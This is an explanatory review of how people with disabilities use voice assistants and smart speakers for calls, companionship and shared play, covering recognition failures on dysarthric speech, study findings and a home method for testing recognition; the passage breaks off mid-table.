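# Voice assistants in the social lives of people with disabilities: uses, barriers and unequal benefit

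## How voice assistants work and how people with disabilities came to use them

A voice assistant is software that answers or acts on spoken requests. Alexa, Siri and Google's assistants are the best known. Many people use one through a smart speaker, a household loudspeaker with microphones and sometimes a screen. It can play music, read out the weather, switch lights and place calls. Amazon, Google and Apple sell these speakers to the general public, not as disability equipment. People with disabilities began using them, often because a relative gave them one, and found some uses that surprised researchers.

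Before voice assistants, blind people already had screen readers, programs that read out what is on a screen, and people who could not type had dictation software. Smart speakers let people use speech technology from across a room, without having to hold, look at or reach a device. Someone who could not get out of bed could turn off the light, phone a relative or play a quiz with whoever was in the room. But voice control has its own requirements, which are easiest to see by following a single request.

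### One request from start to finish

A voice assistant's microphones pick up sound all the time, and a small program on the device compares the last few moments of it with a wake word, such as "Alexa". The assistant processes a request such as "call my sister" only after it detects a match. The user therefore has to remember the wake word and pronounce it much as other people do. *Exploring the Accessibility of Home-Based, Voice-Controlled Intelligent Personal Assistants* (Pradhan, 2018) describes an 89-year-old who had trouble remembering how to wake the device and a 65-year-old man who called it "Alexis". Manufacturers could accept looser matches, but then the television would wake the device more often.

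After the device detects its wake word, it records what follows and usually sends the recording to the maker's servers. The user has to be close enough, louder than the background noise and ready to speak at once, and the household has to accept a live microphone. Of the 16 blind and low-vision owners Pradhan interviewed, six worried that the device was always listening and recording, and one of them unplugged it for sensitive conversations.

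Next the system has to detect when the request is over, a step called endpointing. Systems often assume that a pause of a certain length means the speaker has finished. That assumption is wrong for many people who stutter, whose speech has involuntary repetitions, prolongations and silent blocks, and for anyone who needs time to find a word. If the silence limit is short, the system treats "call my..." as a complete request. Echo owners with and without speech impairments complained of this.

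Speech recognition then converts the recording into text. The software uses recorded speech to learn which words best fit the sounds and which words tend to follow one another. It therefore works best with typical speech, meaning speech like that of most people in those recordings. Dysarthria, unclear speech caused by weak or poorly coordinated speech muscles, makes the sounds differ from the learned patterns. Developers measure accuracy at this stage by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken, but a single wrong word can make a short request fail, as when "call my sister" is transcribed as "call my system".

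The assistant then interprets the text. An older command system matches it to one of a fixed list of actions ("call a contact") and picks out the detail it needs ("my sister"), so the user has to know roughly which actions are available and how to ask for them. One reviewer's father, aged 86 and with very limited sight, got less from his Echo than he might have because he could not remember the words that open its skills, Amazon's name for add-on apps. A generative assistant uses a large language model to compose its replies and to choose an action based on the whole sentence and what came before it. It is more likely to handle a request phrased as "Get my sister on the phone" correctly.

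Before a voice assistant can call a user's sister, someone has to connect the device to Wi-Fi, open an account and add her to a contact list. Much of this is done in a phone app, so the user must be able to operate the app or have a helper who can. Ten of the 16 interviewees found setup difficult, and half had problems with the app.

Finally, the assistant speaks a reply, such as "Calling Anna", or asks which sister the user means. The user must hear and understand it, and answer any question in time. A hard-of-hearing reviewer found that the Echo's voice had too much bass and wanted separate settings for speech and music. Repair, which is what the user and the assistant do to recover from a misunderstanding, also usually starts at this stage, and the user does most of the work. The man who said "Alexis" would ask a failed question in about "five different ways" before giving up and asking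 somebody else.

An exchange succeeds only if all seven stages work. If each worked nine times in ten, and failures were independent, the whole exchange would succeed a little under half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). But the failures are not independent. Slow, quiet speech can cause wake-word detection, endpointing and recognition to fail together, so failures are concentrated among the same people.

Makers tend to describe voice assistants more simply. When Amazon launched its generative assistant in Tokyo in October 2026, its regional manager Gianmaria Visconti said the company's mission was to let everyone benefit from technology just by using their voice, according to a transcript on a small Japanese news site, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). In *Beyond being human*, Mukkath Roy, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2019) had asked whether designers limit who can use assistants by modelling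 them on human conversation. The sequence above gives reason to think they do, because prompt turns, short pauses and clear articulation are conventions of one kind of talk, and the system enforces them more strictly than a patient listener would.

### Three kinds of social use

Social use of an assistant means using it to talk or play. People can talk or play with the device itself, for instance by asking it for jokes or telling it about their day. They can use it to reach people who are far away, as in the call to the sister. They can also use it with others in the same room, to share a quiz, a song or a laugh at its mistakes.

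The barriers differ among these uses. In conversation with the device, every turn has to pass through the whole processing chain. In a phone call, only the opening request does. After that, the user is talking to a person, such as a sister who may have understood his speech for forty years. In a shared room, other people can repeat a request that failed, which keeps a game going but can also leave the person with the disability watching rather than playing. Someone whose speech the device rarely recognizes may therefore still benefit a good deal from using it for calls, but very little from chatting with it.

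Reviews of the Echo describe people using it to make calls, for company and to gauge speech. One man with dementia sometimes forgot how to dial a phone but could ask Alexa to call his partner. A reviewer who lived alone and was housebound for three months after spinal surgery was glad to have "someone" to talk to. When Alexa responded to a man with autism, his parents took it as a sign that his speech was improving.

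### Two places to locate disability

Suppose a man has dysarthria, and his sister understands him but his smart speaker does not. One view locates the disability in his impaired speech muscles, and the remedy is therapy, practice or a device that compensates. The other locates it in the fit between him and his surroundings, since the same speech works with one listener and fails with another. On this view, a better recogniser, a longer pause or a button would remove the failure. The first view accounts for things that no redesign abolishes, such as pain, fatigue or the progress of a disease, while the second draws attention to what a designer or a household can change now. The two views can also lead to different judgements of the same event. A parent wrote that Alexa had forced a daughter with a speech impediment to slow down and enunciate, and that the family now understood her better.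 This is plain progress on the first view and still welcome on the second, though the second also calls for asking why the child did all the adapting.

### What Echo owners reported in 2017

*Accessibility came by accident* (Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater, 2018) is an early, broad study of who was using these devices. It consists of a content analysis of 346 Amazon Echo reviews that mention users with disabilities, and 16 interviews. Pradhan's master's thesis covers both in detail.

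For the first part, the researchers collected 61,577 reviews by confirmed purchasers of three Echo models in June 2017 and searched them for 108 words connected with disability. Of the 792 reviews this found, they kept the 478 that were actually about disability, then dropped 132 that only imagined a disabled user. That left 346, or about one in 180 of the reviews collected. Visual impairments appeared in 37.9% of these, motor or mobility impairments in 30.6%, speech impairments in 13.6%, cognitive impairments in 11.8% and hearing loss in 4.6%.

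The reviewers were happy. Their average rating was 4.5 out of 5, and 14.2% of them wrote about greater independence. Music was the commonest use in both parts of the study, but the two parts give different pictures of play:

| Use | Share of 346 reviews | Interviewees (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 34.7% | 15 |
| Looking up information | 18.5% | 9 |
| Weather | 17.5% | 14 |
| Audiobooks | 15.6% | 7 |
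| News | 10.1% | 12 |
| Timers | 6.7% | 12 |
| Games | 5.2% | 9 |

Some of the gap arises because the interviewees, unlike the reviewers, were all blind or had low vision. But much of it probably comes from the method. An interviewer can ask about uses that a reviewer might not think to mention, so Pradhan treats the review counts as minimums. This matters for social uses such as games, because a low count in the reviews is weak evidence that few people played them. Calling is even harder to judge, because some reviewers wrote before Amazon added voice calls and listed them as a missing feature. Five of the interviewees used their devices to call people.

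Recognition of impaired speech went better than the researchers had expected. Of 31 reviews that involved a user with a speech impairment and commented on recognition, 23 included something positive. "Most humans cannot understand me, but Alexia can," one person wrote. Ten described difficulties, such as having to speak loudly and enunciate. Another user gave commands with a device for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes picture boards, speech-generating devices and other means of supplementing or replacing speech. Some reviewers (4.9%) described trouble remembering commands or keywords. Eight interviewees either struggled to find out what the device could do or wished for a feature that it already had.

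The figure of 23 out of 31 is not a success rate, because buyers who expect the device to fail on a relative's speech do not buy it and so never review it. Pradhan makes this point about people with more severe impairments, and adds that the sample leans towards early adopters with money to spend. Two thirds of the reviews came from someone other than the user, mostly a son, daughter, spouse or parent, and people who chose the device as a present may judge it generously. The search terms included dysarthria and stutter but not cerebral palsy, a common cause of dysarthria, so the search would have missed a review that named only that condition. The study establishes that people with many kinds of disability used and valued the Echo, but purchasers' reviews cannot show how often it fails such people or what happened to those who gave up. The interviews leave the same gap, since all 16 interviewees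 owned a device and the researchers found some of them through Facebook groups for Echo and Google Home users.

### The change to generative assistants

All of that concerned command systems. By December 2026 the three big makers are replacing them, at different speeds.

Amazon has gone furthest. Its generative version, Alexa+, comes at no extra charge with a Prime subscription (Hively, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, 2026). It opened to all Canadians in June (Quintet, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians*, 2026). Early access in Japan began only on 29 October, and people there without Prime will later pay 3,000 yen a month (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*, 2026). Amazon (2026) puts users of "the new Alexa experiences" in the hundreds of millions, but this figure doesn't show what share of all Alexa owners they are. The current Echo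 Dot costs $99.99.

Google began offering Gemini for Home in autumn 2025. Owners can choose whether to switch until 2 August 2027, when Google will retire the old Assistant on speakers and displays, according to a company notice reported by Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Google promises Gemini on all devices, but Schenck expects trouble with some older ones.

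Apple's speakers lag behind its phones in getting Siri AI, the rebuilt version of Siri. It arrived with the autumn 2026 software but runs only on newer devices (Christoffel, 2026, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*). The $149 HomePod mini 2 will get it through a later update, which had not arrived by 13 November, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026). Requests that draw on personal information will also need a recent iPhone or iPad nearby. Older HomePods will never get Siri AI, and mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI auf alten HomePods* (2026) adds that the European Union is left out for now. Apple's newsroom lists HomeView, its new home display, as on sale since 13 November.

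So two households with similar speakers may have quite different systems, and anyone who applies the 2017 findings needs to check which system a household has. The findings most likely to be out of date concern interpretation. One reviewer estimated that the Echo could not answer about 80% of questions, and others could not recall exact commands. A language model should ease both problems, but it helps much less with the stages before interpretation. It can sometimes guess a garbled word from its context, but it cannot recover a request that never woke the device or that endpointing cut in half. New hardware may help with those earlier stages. Amazon advertises a chip in the Echo Dot that improves the detection of conversation and filters background noise, though filtering noise is a different problem from understanding dysarthria.

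A few benefits could shrink. The girl who learned to slow down did so because the old system forced her to, and a more tolerant one might not. People who learned a handful of commands by rote, perhaps over months, face a change they did not choose. Steele (2026) writes in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* that people have mostly complained about the move to Gemini, although some converts now praise its speed. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* that Google was still fixing faults in follow-up commands and in stopping playback in November 2026. Someone who cannot reach the speaker may have no other way to stop the music.

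Companionship is the least certain of all. In 2017, 6.7% of reviewers described the Echo as a companion, although it gave only stock replies. Siri AI can now recall earlier conversations, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026), and Amazon reports that customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times as much as before. Neither the 2017 reviews nor Amazon's figure, which measures how much customers in general talk, can show whether talking to an assistant makes people with disabilities less lonely.

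## Deciding what social purpose the assistant should serve

A speaker can work well for phone calls but poorly as a companion, so anyone choosing one for social reasons does better to start from what the person lacks than from what the device offers. A man who can't dial, but whose sister would gladly talk to him every evening, needs a reliable way to call her. Someone who spends long hours alone may want a voice in the room. In some homes, the problem is that the family's usual pastimes leave one member out.

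### Talking with the device

The clearest evidence of how much people chat to a speaker, and when, comes from a study of one Italian woman with Down syndrome. The condition is the most common genetic cause of intellectual disability, which means lifelong limits in learning and everyday skills. In *Interacting with Alexa*, Senette (2026) followed her through nine months at home with an Amazon Echo Pop, using the device's logs, audio recordings and notes on what happened in the house. The woman had earlier given up on a tablet because its menus and icons were too hard to use. Her main pastime was listening to an MP3 player, and she thought of music as whatever was on it.

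She took to the Echo and kept using it. The logs contain about 600 to 850 interactions in most months. There were none in August 2025, when the device was deliberately left off, and the following September was the busiest month. She most often asked for music, and she used the device most between six and seven in the evening. Relational talk, such as greetings and chat, made up 10 to 16% of each month's interactions. Senette counted 726 instances of it, or between two and three a day: 565 social exchanges, 69 farewells, 48 greetings, 32 questions asked out of curiosity and 12 polite expressions. None were hostile. The woman said good morning and goodnight to Alexa and asked how it was doing, mostly when nobody else was there.

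Senette describes this sociable side as growing over time. The field notes support this for the early period, since the greetings began only once the user was used to the device, but the monthly share of relational talk showed no statistically significant rise (rank correlation 0.38, p = .31). A person can evidently chat to a speaker every day and still use it mainly to play music.

She had to learn how to make requests the device would understand. At first she pronounced the wake word "Alessa", and she seemed to gain confidence when she found that the device responded without perfect pronunciation. "Stop" and "notification" stayed difficult because they were not part of her everyday vocabulary. She could replace "stop" with the Italian for "enough" or "skip", but she had no substitute for "notification", so commands that used it often failed. She also liked her music loud, and the device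 then sometimes failed to recognise "Alexa, stop". Very short commands were no more reliable than long ones. About half of her two-word phrases failed, whereas 59% of her full sentences got her exactly what she wanted.

Retries, meaning commands she repeated after a failure, fell from about 20% to under 10%. Senette attributes the drop to adaptation and warns against interpreting it as improved speech. Some of the drop might also have come from the user giving up on requests that never worked, which can't be ruled out from the retry rate.

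A different kind of failure appeared later, once she trusted the device and began to ask follow-up questions. Alexa handled each request separately, so when she asked what was on television that evening and then why a certain programme was not listed, it would reply that it didn't know how to answer. She also had to repeat the wake word at every turn. A trial of two or three weeks would probably have missed these problems, because she was still giving single commands then. Senette expects generative assistants to keep track of a conversation better, but notes that there is hardly any evidence yet on how accessible they are to people with Down syndrome.

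Alexa also started some exchanges itself, with reminders that addressed her by name and told her, for example, to take her medication or put on her glasses before going out. She often answered aloud before doing what the reminder suggested. She completed the task after 1,280 of 1,350 prompts, and took her medication after all 270 reminders for it. Her caregiver had previously done most of the reminding, with an estimated success rate of about 50%. Senette did not test whether an ordinary alarm would have worked as well. A household relying on such reminders also needs another arrangement for when the speaker is off, as the month without the device showed.

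All of this comes from one person, with no comparison. Senette leaves out most personal details to protect the woman's identity, so it is hard to judge how closely another person with Down syndrome resembles her. The case shows that an adult with an intellectual disability can chat socially with a commercial smart speaker every day for months, and it identifies what got in the way. How common such sustained use is remains unknown.

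Older people who were not selected for having a disability met the same limit on conversation. Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She’s Gone*, placed Echo Dots with 13 people over 60 who lived alone and had never used such a device. The title quotes a participant who received a friendly personal greeting, tried to keep talking and found that the device had stopped responding. Twelve of the 13 liked its "quiet presence", the researchers' term for things like a morning greeting, a joke or music in an otherwise silent flat. One called these "signs of life". Users can reasonably expect an older command system to interrupt the silence pleasantly, but those hoping for a conversation are likely to be disappointed, perhaps more so after a few months than in the first week.

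### Calling and messaging

Five of Pradhan's 16 interviewees already used their speakers for calls, but most evidence on how remote contact affects disabled people is about phones and computers.

*People with intellectual disabilities living in care facilities engaging in virtual social contact*, a systematic review, describes young adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities who received text messages from family and staff. They liked receiving the messages, but some did not understand how to write one and phoned back instead. Asking a voice assistant to place a call would spare them the writing. Support staff thought that texting family and friends made residents less lonely, though this is an impression, not a measurement. On Facebook, adults with intellectual disabilities mostly contacted people they also met offline. If voice calls follow the same pattern, they will mainly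 strengthen existing relationships, and people with nobody to call will gain little.

The right arrangement depends on which part of calling the person can't manage.

Some people cannot speak clearly enough for a voice assistant to understand them. *Possible assistive technology solutions for people with moderate to severe/profound intellectual and multiple disabilities* describes a system that Lancioni and colleagues developed for people with moderate intellectual disability, little or no clear speech and motor impairments. It uses a smartphone with Google Assistant and a set of small recording devices. Each recorder holds one spoken request, such as for music or a call to a particular person. When the user activates a recorder, it plays the request aloud and the assistant responds. An app alternates these periods of free choice with periods in which the phone gives step-by-step instructions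 for a task. The user can choose whom to call without speaking, but only from the people for whom somebody has made a recording.

Others can talk but cannot press a button to answer a call. For them, *Look Mom*, a piece by the assistive-technology programme AT3 Center, recommends the "Drop In" feature of the Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a screen. It opens a video call without either person using their hands. Because the call connects without being accepted, a relative can appear on the screen while the person receiving it is dressing or has a visitor. That person should therefore have agreed beforehand who may drop in and when.

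A voice assistant could also help people who forget to call family and friends. *Cognitive Reablement Using Digital Voice Assistants for People Living With Dementia or Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes a project in which people with these conditions and their care partners helped design a programme for learning to use Alexa. They wanted lessons in making voice and video calls, with spoken reminders and photographs to prompt them to contact family and friends. One care partner had been putting appointments in an iPad calendar, but "sometimes he doesn't look at it." A spoken reminder would not require him to look at a screen. Participants also asked for prompts to write down their life story, which the device would then show as a narrated video with photographs. This was a design study of what people wanted, and it did not test whether they went on to call anyone more often.

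Sometimes people only want to know that somebody would notice if something happened to them. In *Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents in Affordable Housing* (2026), older tenants named checking in, both between neighbours and by the housing management, as the most important feature a speaker could have. One said that many people in the building had nobody to talk to. For these tenants, opt-in check-ins between neighbours may have to come before features that rely on a contact list, because some tenants may have nobody to put on one.

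When an assistant is used for calls with relatives, the relatives' needs require as much attention as the user's. Relatives have to be willing to answer, at times that suit both sides, and may need an app or device of their own. The user may not know how the calls are made. One of Tang's participants learned from a daughter that their calls had been going through Alexa, because the family had set it up that way. This was convenient, but the participant would not know what to do if the setup stopped working.

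### Sharing the assistant at home

Everyone in earshot shares a smart speaker in a kitchen or living room. For *All in the Same Boat*, Storer, Judge and Branham (2020) interviewed six couples with children, in which only one partner used a screen reader. All the couples had owned a smart speaker for more than two years. In five couples the screen-reader user had been the first to want one, and in the sixth both partners had wanted one from the start.

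Partners with and without sight valued the speaker mainly because it left their eyes and hands free. It also let some families play on a more equal footing. Partners with little or no sight had been left out of many games because they used print or playing cards, but they could join in a spoken quiz. One blind father spent about four hours of Christmas evening with his family and relatives asking their first speaker for jokes and rude noises. He and his son later used it as an intercom to tell each other jokes from different floors. In these examples the device gave family members a reason to talk to each other, which requires far less of the technology than companionship does. In *Speech and Language Practitioners’ Experiences of Commercially Available Voice-Assisted Technology*, speech therapists who worked with people with learning disabilities similarly said that the assistant gave their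 clients more to talk about with staff and family. One therapist had clients say "moo" before the carer asked Google Assistant for the sound of a cow.

Sharing also caused friction. The intercom startled a woman with low vision who had thought she was alone, and in another house it woke people up. A father with low vision competed for the speaker with a son who kept asking about video-game tournaments. An adult son in the same family ordered a MacBook with the stored credit card. The parents were furious but left the card connected, because ordering by voice saved the father trips to the shops. A sighted mother at first did not want "the computer voice in the living room" because she feared it would come between her and her young children.

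In many of these disputes, the partner with a visual impairment had more at stake, because the speaker was often their only accessible way to do something. The sighted partner had alternatives and so could be cautious. One blind woman wanted voice-controlled home equipment, such as a thermostat, but the couple had none because her husband worried about hackers. The screen-reader users also did most of the work of learning new features and teaching them to everyone else. Some were proud of this, though Storer and colleagues doubt that the role was entirely optional.

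A sample of six couples is too small to show how often any of this happens, and all six had kept their speakers. Families who fell out over a speaker and put it away would describe different experiences. The equal footing came from replacing sight with sound, so it would not extend to a relative whose speech the device can't recognise or who can't hear its answers.

In a larger study, *User Study*, Kim, Ugboya and Ogunmwonyi (2025) gave an Echo to 41 people with visual disabilities and 38 sighted people, trained each of them in person and interviewed them after a week of use. Participants with visual disabilities spoke of Alexa as an "e-friend" and enjoyed playing with it, though some had to keep repeating commands because the device misrecognised them. The sighted participants did not mention an emotional side to using it. They liked being able to speak to it quietly, but complained about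 the setup and found its answers weaker than ChatGPT's.

In that study, only the participants with visual disabilities raised privacy concerns. But among Storer's couples, some of the strongest fears came from sighted partners. One man with low vision laughed at his partner's fears, saying that a hacker would learn only that he wanted almond milk. Because eyesight is not a reliable guide to who will object to a microphone in the living room, everyone who lives there has to be asked.

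The word "e-friend" also calls for caution. Kim and colleagues do not say how many of the 41 participants felt this way, and after only a week, novelty could explain much of the feeling. They also gave participants a linked phone and personal help, which few buyers get.

### The dispute over companionship

Supporters of using an assistant for company point first to comfort. Hanley and Azenkot (2021), in *Understanding the Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, interviewed four residents of a retirement community, and all four said the speaker gave them some kind of connection or kept them from feeling alone. A woman in her nineties thought it mattered most to neighbours whose failing sight and hearing kept them in their rooms. Cardiff University's *Smart technology supporting people with learning disabilities in social care settings* also mentions that some older people in social housing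 found the assistant to be company. However, Hanley and Azenkot's study did not include first-hand accounts from the people with the most severe impairments.

One study with disabled participants used a harder test, a loneliness score. Kim and Ugboya (2026), in *Reducción de la soledad en personas con discapacidad visual mediante tecnologías inteligentes*, evidently worked with the same 79 people as the one-week Echo study. Besides the Echo, participants had an iPhone and an Apple Watch connected to it. Before and after the week, they answered three questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, which give a score from 3 (least lonely) to 9.

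| | Visual disability (41 people) | Sighted (38 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 61 | 31 |
| Loneliness before | 4.55 | 4.67 |
| Loneliness after | 4.06 | 4.09 |
| p-value of the change | .056 | .031 |
| Correlation of speaker use with loneliness | −0.47 (19 people) | +0.41 (22 people) |

Both groups became about half a point less lonely. Everyone received the devices, so the study can't separate their effect from that of novelty, attention from researchers or an ordinary good week. It also can't separate the speaker's effect from the phone's. Participants with visual disabilities who used the speaker more tended to be less lonely (a correlation of −0.47), but this result rests on 19 people. Kim and Ugboya also tested eight correlations with loneliness, six for device use and two for time spent walking. Eight independent tests at the usual threshold carry about a one-in-three chance of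 at least one false positive. Sighted participants who used the speaker more tended to be lonelier, perhaps because lonely people turned to it more. The paper's conclusion that the technology demonstrably reduced loneliness is stronger than this design allows.

Kim and Ugboya suggest that the purpose of use might explain the difference between the groups. They cite Park's 2021 study of people with visual disabilities, in which using smart technology to communicate was associated with fewer negative emotions, while using it for entertainment or information was associated with more, including loneliness. This is again a correlation, and people who feel low may want more entertainment. Still, it gives some reason to try using the assistant for calls before using it for chat.

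Average loneliness scores improved in Tang's study too, from 6.62 to 7.92 on a scale where higher means less lonely. Yet 12 of the 13 participants said their sense of social connection had not changed, and Tang and colleagues do not claim to have measured an effect. Researchers visited the participants at home and then contacted them every week for eight weeks, which could itself have raised the score of someone living alone.

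The second argument in favour is that assistants give people practice at talking. In *Smart speaker devices can improve speech intelligibility in adults with intellectual disability*, Smith, Sumner and colleagues (2021) report such an improvement, and the therapists mentioned earlier thought that assistants made clients more aware of their own speech. Clearer speech also helps when talking with people, so this benefit could lead to more human company. But a device rewards speech that it can recognise, and it offers much less practice in other parts of conversation, such as listening to someone talk about a bad day.

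Critics worry that users will come to depend on the device, believe false things about it and see fewer people. The longest study relevant to the last worry is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more for companionship spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link through reduced contact was statistically clear but tiny, with one standard deviation more companionship use going with about 0.02 of a standard deviation lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, contact and well-being in the same survey, so isolation may have led people to use chatbots for companionship, rather than the reverse. The sample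 was not selected for disability, and typing to a romantic or fictional character differs from making small talk with a voice assistant.

Experiments give a more mixed picture. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than talking to a task-based assistant. If that holds for smart speakers, a generative Alexa would relieve loneliness more than the older version. In another study, people who texted every day with a randomly chosen human peer got more relief from loneliness than people who texted an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. Even so, the result suggests that arranging a regular call with almost anybody may relieve loneliness more than a sophisticated AI companion would.

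It helps to distinguish practical from emotional dependence. Tang's participants came to rely on alarms, lists and lights, and a resident in Hanley and Azenkot's study said she depended on Alexa every day for practical information. This is no more worrying than relying on an ordinary household appliance, provided there is a fallback. Emotional dependence would show as distress when the device is away or a preference for it over available people, and none of these speaker studies measured either.

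Evidence that users hold false beliefs about assistants is thin and easy to overread. The woman in Senette's study said "my Alexa" and worried that relatives who used the device would alter its behaviour or preferences. She was partly right about shared accounts, because music services adjust their suggestions to what people play. Asking Alexa how she is doing does not prove a belief that Alexa has feelings, since people also talk to objects they know have none. The harm would come from believing that the device cares about her, will miss her or will fetch help when she is ill. A supporter can ask whether she believes this and correct it without forbidding the greetings. The question is more pressing with generative assistants, which can refer to earlier conversations and sound concerned.

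Whether talking to the assistant reduces human contact depends heavily on what the talk replaces. She mostly chatted with it when she was alone, so it may have filled time that would otherwise have been silent. But the reminders replaced something her caregiver used to do in person. That could have spared them both a daily argument about tablets and left more room for better conversation, or it could have removed a reason for the caregiver to look in. Senette did not measure which happened. Relatives and staff can keep visiting after they install a speaker, and calling someone who would be glad to hear from her, if there is such a person, is the first thing to teach.

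## Testing whether the assistant recognises a person's speech

A man who wants to phone his sister every evening needs a smart speaker that recognises "call my sister Anna" nearly every time. He can't judge from published accuracy figures whether it will, because they are averages of other people's results. His family can test it in about a week with a notebook and a phone.

### Why recognition fails on unusual speech

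Speech recognisers do best on the kinds of speech that are common in their training recordings. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) reports that Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio in its early versions and about 5 million in a later one. Very little of that is likely to be dysarthric speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) notes that between 2008 and 2023 the largest public English collection suitable for correcting this held only 22 hours from 16 people. Over those years the lowest error rates fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria and by a factor of three for people with it, so the relative gap between the groups widened.

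When slurred consonants fit several words about equally well, the recogniser tends to output the word that is most common in that position, which can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. In the tests reported in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribed "The misguided souls have lost their way" as "The soldiers have lost." It transcribed another speaker's "Usually minus several buttons" as text that looks like Welsh.

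Dysarthria also varies too much for software to treat it as a single accent. People with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly, flatly and breathily. Other people with dysarthria speak very fast or very slowly, stress the ends of words or separate their syllables. A recogniser trained on one of these patterns may still fail on another.

One person's speech pattern can be quite regular, though. Condado has cerebral palsy, and strangers mostly don't understand him. When he was Lobo's student more than 25 years ago, a classmate had to interpret his questions. Lobo gradually got used to his speech and now understands nearly all of it. Condado and Lobo reasoned that software could learn to do the same if it had enough examples.

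### A test to run at home

The test starts with about ten phrases that the person needs, with real names in them, such as "Call my sister Anna". The list also includes "stop", because the person has to be able to end music or a call as well as start it. If the device offers a choice of wake words, the person should try them all and keep the easiest.

It is best to agree on a pass mark before anyone tries the device, for example that calls to Anna must go through at the first attempt nine times in ten. Otherwise a family that has just bought the device will be tempted to call any result a success. Developers face the same temptation. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, say that setting pass marks in advance stopped them from adopting changes that suited only one group of test speakers.

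The person then says each phrase to the device twice a day on five different days, in the usual room and at the usual distance. At least one session should take place when the person is tired, because a single test on a good morning would miss the effect of fatigue. In *Design recommendations based on speech analysis for disability-friendly interfaces* (Vigouroux, Vella and colleagues, 2023), a woman with cerebral palsy reported that voice control became difficult for her when she was tired.

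If the person agrees, the family can record each attempt on a phone. They can then check what the person said and replay it to a different smart speaker, or to the same one after a software update. The recordings deserve the same care as medical notes, since a voice can reveal a health condition. Live attempts are still needed, because a recording doesn't show whether the person would slow down, try again or lose patience when the assistant fails to understand.

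For each attempt, a helper writes down the words the person meant to say, the words the device recognised, whether it completed the request, and anything unusual. Some assistants keep a written history of requests in their app, where the helper can find the recognised words. Without this history, the helper can still count completed requests.

The word error rate compares the two sets of words:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

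Suppose the man says "Alexa call my sister Anna" and the transcript leaves out "Anna". That is one deletion in five words, so the error rate is 20%. The call may still fail, because the assistant has lost the word that identifies the person to call. Other transcripts of the same request show how loosely the error rate tracks the outcome:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Likely outcome |
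|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa call my sister | 1 deletion | 20% | No call, or a question about which sister |
| Alexa call sister Anna | 1 deletion | 20% | Calls Anna |
| Alexa call my sister Hannah | 1 substitution | 20% | No call, or a call to the wrong person |
| Alexa please do call my sister Anna | 2 insertions | 40% | Calls Anna |

Speech recognition software often gets names wrong. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined transcripts of 13 men with non-standard British accents. The software often replaced verbs and proper nouns, and most of its substitutions changed the meaning. The men were not selected for a speech disability, but a request to call someone depends on a verb and a name. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example from impaired speech. One system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", with an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how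 to spell exercise", which has a higher error rate of 40% but preserves the meaning of the question.

The rate can also exceed 100%, since a transcript can contain any number of extra words. In one of Alsayegh and Masood's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell into a loop and produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. Researchers therefore usually cap the rate for each sentence at 100%, and a family can do the same.

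When a person stutters, testers have to decide whether the correct transcript includes the repeated words. If someone says "call, call my sister Anna", a speech therapist may want both words transcribed, while the speaker just wants the assistant to phone Anna. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) argues that a system can look best for stuttered speech simply because it removes the stuttering without flagging it. The Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois collection of disabled people's speech, scores each transcript both with and without such repetitions and keeps the lower error. For a home test, the right comparison is with the words the speaker intended.

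The tester needs to count both the requests that succeed on the first attempt and those that succeed within, say, three attempts. Someone who always succeeds on the third try completes every request, but two thirds of their attempts fail. That may be tolerable for playing music but unbearable for a daily phone call. Ten attempts per phrase are enough to separate phrases that work from phrases that don't, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 60% to 98%.

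The helper's notes on what went wrong matter as much as the totals. The device may have failed to wake, stopped listening during a pause, recognised the wrong words, or recognised the right words and done the wrong thing. Finally, the sister can listen to the recordings without seeing the list and write down what she hears. If she understands nearly everything and the device recognises little, the speech probably has a pattern that software could learn. If she can't follow it either, a button or a picture board is more likely to help than another recogniser.

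### What to expect at different severities

In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 recorded utterances by eight people with dysarthria. Five of the speakers had cerebral palsy and three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Four of the services were conventional speech recognisers, and four were multimodal large language models, which accept sound as well as text and might be expected to work out an unclear word from its context. The researchers did not adapt any service to the speakers.

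| Average word error rate | Mild (2 people) | Moderate (2 people) | Severe (4 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conventional recognisers* | | | |
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
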